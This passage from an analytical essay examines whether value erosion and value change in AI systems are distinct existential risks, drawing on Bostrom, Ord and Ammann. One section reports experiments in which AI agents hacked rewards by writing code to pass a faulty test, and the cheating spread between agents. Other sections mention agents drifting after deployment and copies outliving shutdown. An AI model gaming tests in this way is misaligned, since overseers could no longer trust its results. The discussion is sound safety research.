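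AI systems with stable goals could also preserve a civilisation's values. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but AI systems needn't age, and their operators could reset any that drifted. Stable goals alone wouldn't stop the selection, though, because all agents in the table above have perfectly stable values and the hobbyists' share of all resources still falls below 1 per cent. Assadi's suggestion works because the AI systems also make the important decisions and enforce the laws, so they can restrain agents with other values.

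Agents could also compete as hard as possible now and pursue what they value later, once they are safe from rivals. Galaxy groups might become safe in tens of billions of years, when the expansion of the universe cuts them off from one another. Agents would have to keep their purpose throughout a very long competition. Making sure that each generation of successors shares their values could also make them slower than agents who don't care what their successors value.

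The remedies have their own dangers. A world government could become a global tyranny, and Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that such a regime might be unusually stable because, with no rivals to keep up with, it could forbid all change. A world government might also not last long enough to matter. If it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape nearly all the time that the Earth remains habitable.

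### When erosion would be an existential catastrophe

Assadi argues that value erosion could plausibly be an existential catastrophe. The best possible future might be many times better than a good one. The traits that help agents compete may overlap with those that make a future good, but there is no reason to expect a perfect match. An evolutionary future could therefore fall drastically short of the best without being worthless. Assadi leaves open how good or bad such a future would be, and so does not show that it is likely to be a catastrophe.

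The answer also depends on the definition. Suppose a future that humanity chooses is worth 100, an evolutionary one is worth 5 and extinction is worth 0. If the chosen and evolutionary futures were equally likely beforehand, the expected value was 52.5, and settling into the evolutionary one destroys just over 90 per cent of it. That would narrowly exceed the 90 per cent threshold Greaves suggests for her definition. If the evolutionary future was already 90 per cent likely, the expected value was only 14.5, and the loss of about 66 per cent would fall below the threshold. Her definition therefore has the odd result that erosion counts less as a catastrophe the more likely it was beforehand. Bostrom's definition avoids this because it compares the outcome with what humanity could have achieved.

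For the same reason, erosion may be hard to prevent. Assadi points out that if competition leaves decision-makers with little influence over history, we should doubt that our own decisions can stop the erosion. Bostrom, however, concludes that the choices that matter may come early, because a colonisation race could be impossible to halt once it has begun, even though the loss itself might take very long.

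### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Recent experiments show that bad conduct can spread quickly through a group of AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a particular test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

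Only 7 per cent of these agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

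Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was meant to cheat in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds when honest agents said nothing, but was only 12 per cent at the end when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

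These results are good evidence about how agents behave in groups, but not yet about lasting changes in values. The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed throughout. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat carried the habit over to a second problem in the same conversation, where 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen an empty record. But when fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

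The agents may have changed only their beliefs about what was allowed. Just telling single agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty record and no such message. Agents could also learn a working method from the cheats they saw, which could explain why some copied even cheats that had been rejected.

The cheating also spread differently from value erosion. Agents copied their neighbours, whereas in Bostrom's scenario some types outgrow others. Copying and selection could combine if developers trained new models on work that an unreliable check had accepted, because cheating would then help shape the next generation. Vaid calls it an open problem whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory or training set would cause lasting misalignment.

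Cheating has also spread between agents outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that learned exploits from other agents through a message board. It isn't yet clear how strong the influence was. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted misaligned agents as well as encouraging them.

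### When AI changes what people value

AI could also change human values while its own stay the same. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, Nora Ammann argues that designers of AI systems have to take this into account. Her premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems can increasingly affect how those values change. AI could therefore do harm by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones.

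Legitimacy concerns how a change happens, not whether the new values are better. Someone who volunteers at a hospice and gradually comes to care more about the dying has changed her values legitimately. If someone secretly drugged a miser to make him generous, the result might be an improvement, but the change would be illegitimate. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, Ammann bases the distinction on self-determination. A change is illegitimate if people can't guide it themselves or correct its course, or if something seriously hinders them.

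Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, presents a dilemma about whether anyone can determine their own values in this way. If my new values follow from my old ones, I am only working out what I already cared about, and if they don't, the change isn't my own doing. Callard answers that earlier efforts can depend on later values. The volunteer's early efforts make sense as attempts to reach a value that she doesn't yet fully hold. This leaves room for self-determined change, but it means we can't identify such change just by checking whether the new values follow from the old ones.

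AI could block legitimate changes in people's values by serving a fixed and simplified version of what they want. Suppose a museum tells an AI system to maximise visitor numbers. The system plans every exhibition to meet this target, and the curators gradually stop asking what visitors learn. They might have come to value something richer if they had kept making the decisions themselves. Ammann uses the term "value collapse" for the way explicit measures can crowd out the values they were meant to represent.

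### The test of a recommender system

Ammann's main example of illegitimate change is a recommender system, which chooses what users see on a video or social media site. She uses a measure by Hardt and colleagues called "performative power", a company's ability to change its users' behaviour. A company with little of this power can only predict what people will do, while one with a lot can also make its predictions come true.

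Suppose a viewer chooses cooking videos 40 per cent of the time and news or sport otherwise. A system that always predicts cooking is right 40 per cent of the time. If it fills her page with cooking until she watches it 80 per cent of the time, the same prediction is right twice as often. Ammann considers such shifts illegitimate when they change users' values, because users play no active part in them. The order of recommendations and the use of psychological weaknesses also make it harder for users to change course. Similarly, someone who always wants a burger and fries might be easier for an AI assistant to satisfy.

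The criterion works well for a system that hides what it is doing and makes itself hard to leave, but it is less clear for a viewer who happens to see a few bird videos and becomes a keen birdwatcher. She didn't set out to change, but neither does someone whose friend drags her along birdwatching. If every unplanned influence were illegitimate, most of the values people learn in childhood would be illegitimate too. Whether she can correct course seems a more useful test here. If she can see why the site recommends bird videos and can easily stop them, her new interest looks legitimate. Her being glad of it now isn't enough, because successful brainwashing could also leave people glad.

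The 80 per cent figure doesn't by itself show that her values have changed. She might watch cooking videos just because they are at the top of the page, and go back to news as soon as the order changes. Ammann accepts that performative power measures more than value change, though she expects the two will usually occur together.

A commenter on Ammann's post disputes her account of the mechanism, writing that most current recommender systems choose whatever a user is most likely to engage with right now. These systems don't plan to make users more predictable, and clickbait may even make users less so. If people's tastes become more alike, this is usually a side effect. The commenter sees a greater danger in systems trained to get good results over many steps, because they can learn that changing the user is an effective way to succeed. Ammann largely agrees, but points out that economic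 pressures on companies can push in the same direction even if no single system plans ahead.

The objection also makes the problem harder to solve. Even a completely benevolent company would face it, because nobody knows how to specify exactly which changes in values are legitimate, whereas the idea of performative power implies that the fault lies with companies pursuing profit. The commenter suggests judging an AI system's actions by the preferences a person would have had without it. This would limit the damage, but it could also rule out good changes that only happen with the system's help, such as when someone takes up birdwatching who would never have discovered it on her own.

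An AI system designed to give people what they want could succeed by changing what they want. If it did this to nearly everyone and they lost the ability to change course, the result could be a desired dystopia. Anyone who then compared the system's values with its users' values would find no mismatch. To detect the problem, they would need to know what people valued before and how their values changed.

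## Whether value change in AI is a category of its own

An AI system whose values start out sound and later change might kill everyone or do no harm. The table shows where six such cases fit in Bostrom's 2013 scheme, which sorts existential catastrophes by outcome.

| What happens after the AI system's values change | Class in Bostrom's scheme | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It kills everyone before humanity reaches technological maturity. | Human extinction | Nobody is left to reach maturity. |
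| (b) It blocks better technology for ever. | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | People survive but never reach maturity. |
| (c) It ruins a mature civilisation because of a flaw present from the start. | Flawed realisation (ephemeral) | The way humanity reached maturity made the decline inevitable. |
| (d) It ruins a mature civilisation after a later event that nobody could have foreseen. | Subsequent ruination | The civilisation started with good prospects and lost them. |
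| (e) People notice the change and correct it in time. | No existential catastrophe | The loss isn't permanent. |
| (f) It comes to hold better values. | No existential catastrophe | Humanity's prospects improve. |

Some of these verdicts depend on details. In case (a), if the AI system counts as part of humanity in the broad sense, humanity hasn't died out, and the outcome depends on what the system does next. Case (c) would be subsequent ruination if the flaw only made a decline more likely.

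Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe depend on whether humanity survives, reaches maturity and keeps its good prospects. None of them requires a change in an AI system's values. A pandemic could cause extinction, a world government could cause permanent stagnation, and a war could ruin a mature civilisation. Value change in AI would be another cause of these outcomes, so it doesn't need its own class.

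Value change would justify a new outcome category only if it produced an outcome that the existing categories leave out. The best candidate is a future in which values never settle. AI systems and people might keep changing one another's values, with most of them approving of each step, until nothing anyone cares about today is left. Ord describes an existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures, but in this future nothing seems to be locked in.

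Value drift could itself be permanent. Suppose that in one century out of every hundred, the world's values are good and people use their resources well, while the other 99 centuries are worthless. The world then achieves 1 per cent of the possible value. Although every bad period ends, the average never improves. In a mature civilisation, this would be flawed realisation if the drift was inevitable from the start, and subsequent ruination if it wasn't. It also fits Ord's description, because values keep drifting in every future still open to humanity.

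### Different causes and different safeguards

Value change has a better claim to be a separate cause category. The argument has two premises:

1. Risks that need different prevention belong in different categories.
2. A change in values after a sound start needs different prevention from bad initial values.

Other classifications of AI risk rely on something like the first premise. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different catastrophes dominate at different stages of AI development, and that each stage needs its own approach to safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates misaligned autonomous systems, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and notes that these may differ in their causes and in the safeguards they require.

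Taken literally, the premise would create too many categories, splitting value change into at least four and probably splitting those again. An AI system's values could change through further training, long-term memory, moral arguments or a handover to a successor. Screening the training data does little about a persuasive argument, and checking the memory does little about a badly designed successor. It is more reasonable to separate two risks when grouping them together would lead people to make bad decisions.

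Bad initial values and later changes meet this weaker condition. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of starting with bad values, and a system with good values has a 10 per cent chance of losing them in use. The chance of ending up with bad values is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent

If developers had a perfect test and released only systems that started with good values, the chance would fall to 10 per cent. Developers who knew only the total of 19 per cent couldn't tell how much the test would help.

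The second premise is partly true, because some safeguards work against both dangers and others against only one.

| Safeguard | Bad values from the start | Change after a sound start |
|---|---|---|
| Better training before release | Helps | Helps if it also makes the values stable |
| Tests before release | Help | Can't detect a change that hasn't happened yet |
| Restoring an earlier copy | Doesn't help, because that copy has bad values too | Helps |
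| Limiting memory and further training | Doesn't help, and might prevent a correction | Helps |
| Monitoring during use | Helps | Helps |
| Limiting the system's power | Helps | Helps |

Some recent work on AI agents supports separate safeguards for the period after release. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes agents whose behaviour changes over long interactions without retraining, which is a problem for safety strategies that focus on training. *Artificial Id* (2026) maps the risks of agents that keep running and adapting. It lists behaviour change during operation separately from other risks, such as copies that keep running after someone shuts down the original. Both papers are about behaviour, so they don't show that final values change in the same way.

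The two dangers also differ in how often they arise, because a system starts only once but its values could change in any year. If the annual chance of a dangerous change were 0.1 per cent, the total chance would be about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. But the annual chance might not stay the same. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, drift slowed because developers kept removing the agents that drifted fastest. If the annual chance started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the total chance would never exceed about 18 per cent.

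Clymer and colleagues compare AI agents to the initially loyal citizens of an authoritarian country. Each citizen turns into a rebel about once a decade on average, and the regime spends a tenth of national income on finding rebels, scanning everyone's brain as they leave home and staging fake uprisings to see who joins. Many religions and ideologies have survived with much weaker protection, so perhaps alignment could too. But the regime can never stop looking for rebels, whereas a developer worried only about bad initial values could stop testing once the system had passed.

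A late change may also be harder to correct than an early one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term "capability–control gap" for

G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t)

where:

- C<sub>AI</sub>(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences.
- C<sub>control</sub>(t) stands for people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems at that time.

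Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula only helps to organise the question. Suppose developers could easily correct a system in its first month. Ten years later, when the same system runs power stations and maintains other AI systems, the developers might no longer be able to shut it down safely. The same change in values would then be much more dangerous.

### Where an existing taxonomy puts it

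Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) already separates systems that become dangerous after deployment from those that become dangerous before it. It also sorts them by whether the danger arises on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently. *Independently* means the cause lies in the AI system itself, for example if it improves itself until it becomes dangerous. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used this taxonomy as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

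Value change doesn't fit into just one of the eight boxes. After deployment, it could happen in all four ways:

- On purpose: a thief retrains a stolen system to help with burglaries.
- By mistake: a badly designed update damages the system's values.
- Through the environment: misleading material builds up in the system's memory until it adopts a new goal.
- Independently: the system argues itself out of its original values.

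The "after deployment" row in *The AI risk repository* is broader than value change. It includes the use of a language model to produce fake news for political gain, even though the model's values may not have changed.

The row also depends on a clear date of deployment. If a company updates a system every week and the system keeps learning in between, there may be no single moment when someone could certify that it had started well. "After a sound start" would then have to mean after a chosen version that people had good reason to trust.

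### Was the system misaligned all along?

One might object that a system that later abandons its values was never properly aligned. A bridge that collapses in its first storm was badly built, even if it carried traffic safely until then. Similarly, if developers want a system to keep good values for centuries, and it would give them up after hearing one bad argument, they failed from the start.

Whether value change in AI is a category of its own depends partly on what "alignment" means. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* uses "reflective alignment" for approaches that aim to preserve alignment even when an AI system reflects on its own values, and "unreflective alignment" for approaches that don't. Someone who requires reflective alignment would say a system that reasons its way out of good values was misaligned from the start. On the unreflective view, alignment can be a matter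 of degree, so a system's alignment might survive a little reflection but not a lot.

The essay *The alignment stability problem* accepts that becoming aligned and staying aligned are the same problem for some designs, because a sufficiently intelligent agent with one coherent goal would try to keep it. But the essay predicts that advanced systems will have many goals and keep learning after release, which could change how they interpret those goals. Reflection might even lead such a system to drop all its goals except one.

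A reader of the essay thinks value learning, in which a system keeps learning what people want, has largely solved this problem, though the reader acknowledges that human values can change. The reader has a point, because a system that became slightly worse at predicting what people want could probably still predict that they would want it to fix the mistake. But the method works only as long as the system cares about what people want, and this concern could change too.

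The usual reply to the objection is that a system can pass every test at release and still change. This isn't enough by itself, because the tests might have missed a weakness that was already there. A better reply is to imagine two hospitals that install identical copies of an AI system. A criminal retrains one copy to steal drugs, while the other works well for twenty years. The copies were identical at release, so if the first was misaligned then, the second was too, even though it never did anything wrong.

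If being unable to resist retraining made an AI system misaligned, both copies would be misaligned, but probably so would every other AI system. A system that nobody could retrain would also be dangerous in another way, because its developers couldn't correct their mistakes.

The objection is still right that the stolen copy has become misaligned. Misalignment is a mismatch between a system's values and the ones its developers meant it to have, and the retraining created one. Harmful value change is therefore best understood as one way of becoming misaligned. It can still be a separate category of cause, just as a factory fault and worn brakes can both make a car unsafe but call for different checks.

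Value change and misalignment don't overlap completely, because a system can become misaligned without its values changing. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will fail to fit situations that the use of the AI system creates. For example, when millions of people use AI to write, they face the ethical question of whether a text should reveal that a machine wrote it. If developers had fixed a system's idea of honesty before this question arose, they wouldn't have told the system how to handle it. A system's values can also change without making it misaligned, if the values that people want it to have change in the same way.

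In practice, it may be hard to tell a new value from an old one that has only just become visible, as with the charity's AI system that started buying shares. A commenter on *Value drift threat models* notes that a system getting better at pursuing the goal it always had can look a lot like one whose values are drifting, at least from the outside.

A separate category for later value change could also encourage people to assume that AI systems start out with sound values. One reader of the work by Clymer and colleagues thinks it is wrong to assume that powerful AI systems will start out aligned and that developers will only have to keep them that way. The reader doubts that the good behaviour of current language models settles the question of alignment, but sees a reason for optimism because better methods could account for the known weaknesses of fine-tuning.

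### Value change as a risk factor

A change in an AI system's values causes harm only if the system also has enough power to do damage and people fail to stop it. One could therefore treat value change as an existential risk factor, like a war between great powers.

*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* offers a precedent by treating malevolence and ideological fanaticism in humans as risk factors. A malevolent person is much more dangerous as the ruler of a powerful state than as a private citizen, and an AI system with bad values is likewise much more dangerous when it has a lot of power.

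Calling value change a risk factor fits some cases better than others. Suppose an AI system monitors laboratories for dangerous pathogens, and its values change so that they no longer include safety. Terrorists then steal a virus and release it. The change in values made the pandemic more likely, but the terrorists caused it. If the system itself released the virus because of its new values, it would be odd to call the change only a risk factor. If the change counted as only a risk factor because the system also needs power to cause a catastrophe, then bad initial values would be only a risk factor too.

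Value change can therefore be either a cause or a risk factor, depending on its place in the chain of events. This matters when people add up probabilities, because anyone who included the stolen virus in the totals for both AI and engineered pandemics would count it twice.

### Does AI make later ruin a present concern?

Bostrom thought people could ignore subsequent ruination for practical purposes, because today they can affect what happens after technological maturity only by giving humanity a good start. AI seems to weaken this argument. If a system built this century causes ruin because its values change long after technological maturity, its designers could have made that ruin less likely by designing the system differently.

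Bostrom could reply that a stable AI system is part of a good start. His argument allows for this, but people could then no longer ignore the later dangers, because to design a stable system they would have to think about what might change its values thousands of years later. This is more urgent if lock-in could happen this century, as *Beyond Existential Risk* argues.

AI also weakens Bostrom's reasons for thinking that later ruin is very unlikely. The superintelligent advisers he expected to foresee dangers could become dangerous themselves if their values changed. Settling many planets might not give much protection either. If each of ten planets had an independent 10 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. But if every planet relied on a copy of the same AI system, a single flaw could affect them all, and the chance of losing all ten might be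 close to 10 per cent.

How much today's designers can do depends on how long their influence lasts, and the system they build probably won't be in charge a million years from now. *Value drift threat models* describes a series of AI systems, each of which builds the next, so a value survives only if every system passes it on. The essay predicts that the pursuit of power and the ability to build tools will last because they are useful in almost any environment, whereas no outside pressure would reliably lead the systems to care about people.

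If each handover has a 99 per cent chance of preserving this concern for people, the concern has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 handovers and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. If each handover were 99.99 per cent reliable, those chances would be about 99 and 95 per cent. Designing the first system well would therefore do little to prevent very late ruin unless the handovers were also extremely reliable. People could still affect the outcome by refusing to give such systems control in the first place.

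### Whose values are the standard?

To call a change harmful, people need a standard to judge it by. If an AI system is only a tool, the obvious standard is what its developers and users wanted. But if some AI systems belong to humanity in the broad sense, it is less clear why their developers' wishes should decide. Parents don't usually think a child has gone wrong just because her values differ from theirs.

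Suppose conscious AI successors outnumber people by a thousand to one and gradually lose interest in human art and friendship. They devote themselves to something that nobody alive today would consider worthwhile. One could judge this future by several standards:

- By the values of the people who built the first successors, the change is a disaster. But if the founders of a civilisation could always set the standard, those who accepted slavery could have counted its abolition as a disaster too.
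- By the values of everyone alive at the time, the change is fine, because the successors outvote the people. But this standard favours whoever multiplies fastest. If the successors had killed everyone who disagreed with them, the vote would have been unanimous.
- By what is truly good, whatever anyone thinks, the change could be either. This avoids the other problems, but people disagree about what is truly good and about how to find out.

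The difficulty also arises outside AI. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that definitions of existential risk rely on a standard of value that most people don't share. If a small group of researchers can't choose the standard for everyone alive today, it is hard to see how they could choose it for future generations or for conscious machines.

A partial solution is to count the interests of everyone alive when a change begins. The successors then couldn't make the change look better by killing the people who objected. This deals with Torres's case of the extremist whose copies destroy humanity and live happily afterwards. It doesn't settle how to judge a slow, peaceful change that nobody alive at the start would have wanted but everybody alive at the end approves of.

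### Corruption or progress

If an AI system's values change, there is a question of whether the new values are better or worse than the old ones, even if only one system is affected and it harms nobody. *Value drift threat models* suggests that the system might notice the change and regard it as correct moral reasoning, as people now regard the process that led their society to reject slavery. The system's approval would be weak evidence that its values had improved, because a corrupted system would presumably approve of its new values too.

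Asking whether the system would have approved of the change in advance doesn't help much, because many slave owners would have rejected the values that most people hold now. A system might also accept each of a series of small changes and still end up with values it would originally have rejected. If a system with 100 values replaces a different one every year, it keeps 99 per cent of its values from one year to the next, but has none of the original ones left after a century.

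A more promising approach seems to be to look at how a change happens. Ammann does this for people's values in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*. If her test of self-determination were applied to AI systems, secret retraining by an attacker would fail it. But ordinary training would apparently fail too, because the system doesn't guide it, and a system that freely reasoned its way to contempt for people would pass. For AI systems, a more useful test is whether people can still examine the change and reverse it. A reversible change may still be for the worse, but people who wrongly accept it can undo it later.

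Some apparent moral progress changes people's beliefs but not their final values. *The alignment stability problem* points out that most people who want to help others seem to keep that goal when they gain or lose a religion, and change only their beliefs about how to pursue it. The rejection of slavery may have been partly like this, because some people defended slavery with false beliefs about those they enslaved. An AI system with fixed final values could make this sort of progress by learning more about the world, but it couldn't correct an error in those values.

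Preventing all change in a system's final values would make such an error permanent. Whether this is worth the protection it gives depends on how well people can judge proposed changes. Suppose a system's present values would achieve 60 per cent of the possible value. If people let the system change freely, there is a 30 per cent chance that it improves and achieves everything, and a 70 per cent chance that it gets worse and achieves only 10 per cent. People have three options:

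- Preventing all change gives 60 per cent.
- Allowing any change gives 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37 per cent on average.
- People could also review each change, accepting all improvements and rejecting most harmful changes. If the chance that a harmful change gets through is 10 per cent, the average is 0.3 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 67 per cent.

On these numbers, review is better than preventing all change only if the chance of a harmful change getting through is below 24 per cent. Reviewers who were easy to fool would do more harm than good. But people who chose review could still decide to prevent all change later, whereas they could not reverse a permanent freeze.

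A scheme that sorts risks by cause can include changes in an AI system's values without distinguishing corruption from progress. Identifying the harmful changes requires the same kind of value judgement as deciding whether a mature civilisation has wasted its potential.

### Proposals for a "value risk" category

One could put every risk that comes from bad or changing values into a single category called "value risk". Bostrom's two schemes, Ord's scheme and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* don't include such a category, and the term has no standard meaning. Writers have introduced several narrower terms, but they don't all describe the same kind of thing.

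| Term | What it refers to | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Value extinction | A future run according to values that everyone alive today would consider worthless | An outcome |
| Value erosion | The gradual loss of what matters because of competition | A cause |
| Illegitimate value change | A change in people's values that they can't guide or correct | A cause |
| Inner existential risks | Risks that come mainly from some people's values, goals or beliefs | Risk factors |

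The last term comes from *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, which warns that the terminology is "probably useless and confused". The term is a private label for discussing malevolence and fanaticism, and a weak basis for a new branch of the classification.

The best argument for a broad category is that several of these dangers raise the same practical questions about who can change the values that govern the world and how others can reverse a bad change. These questions arise when developers retrain a powerful AI system, when a government writes a permanent constitution, and when a recommender system affects what millions of people want.

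But "value risk" is a confusing name for this. It could mean a risk to what is valuable, which would include every existential catastrophe, even an asteroid impact. It could also mean a risk from bad values, which would include terrorists who want to kill everyone. Safeguards against terrorists have little in common with safeguards against an AI system that reinterprets its goals.

The category would also overlap with lock-in, even though values change in one and stop changing in the other, because a harmful change often does permanent damage only if something then makes it irreversible. If an AI system's values became worse and the system used its power to stop anyone from changing them back, the result would belong under both headings. But a tyranny that enforced today's moral mistakes forever would be lock-in without any change in values, and values could also drift endlessly without any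 of them becoming permanent. Neither category could therefore replace the other, and anyone who used both would have to avoid counting the same futures twice.
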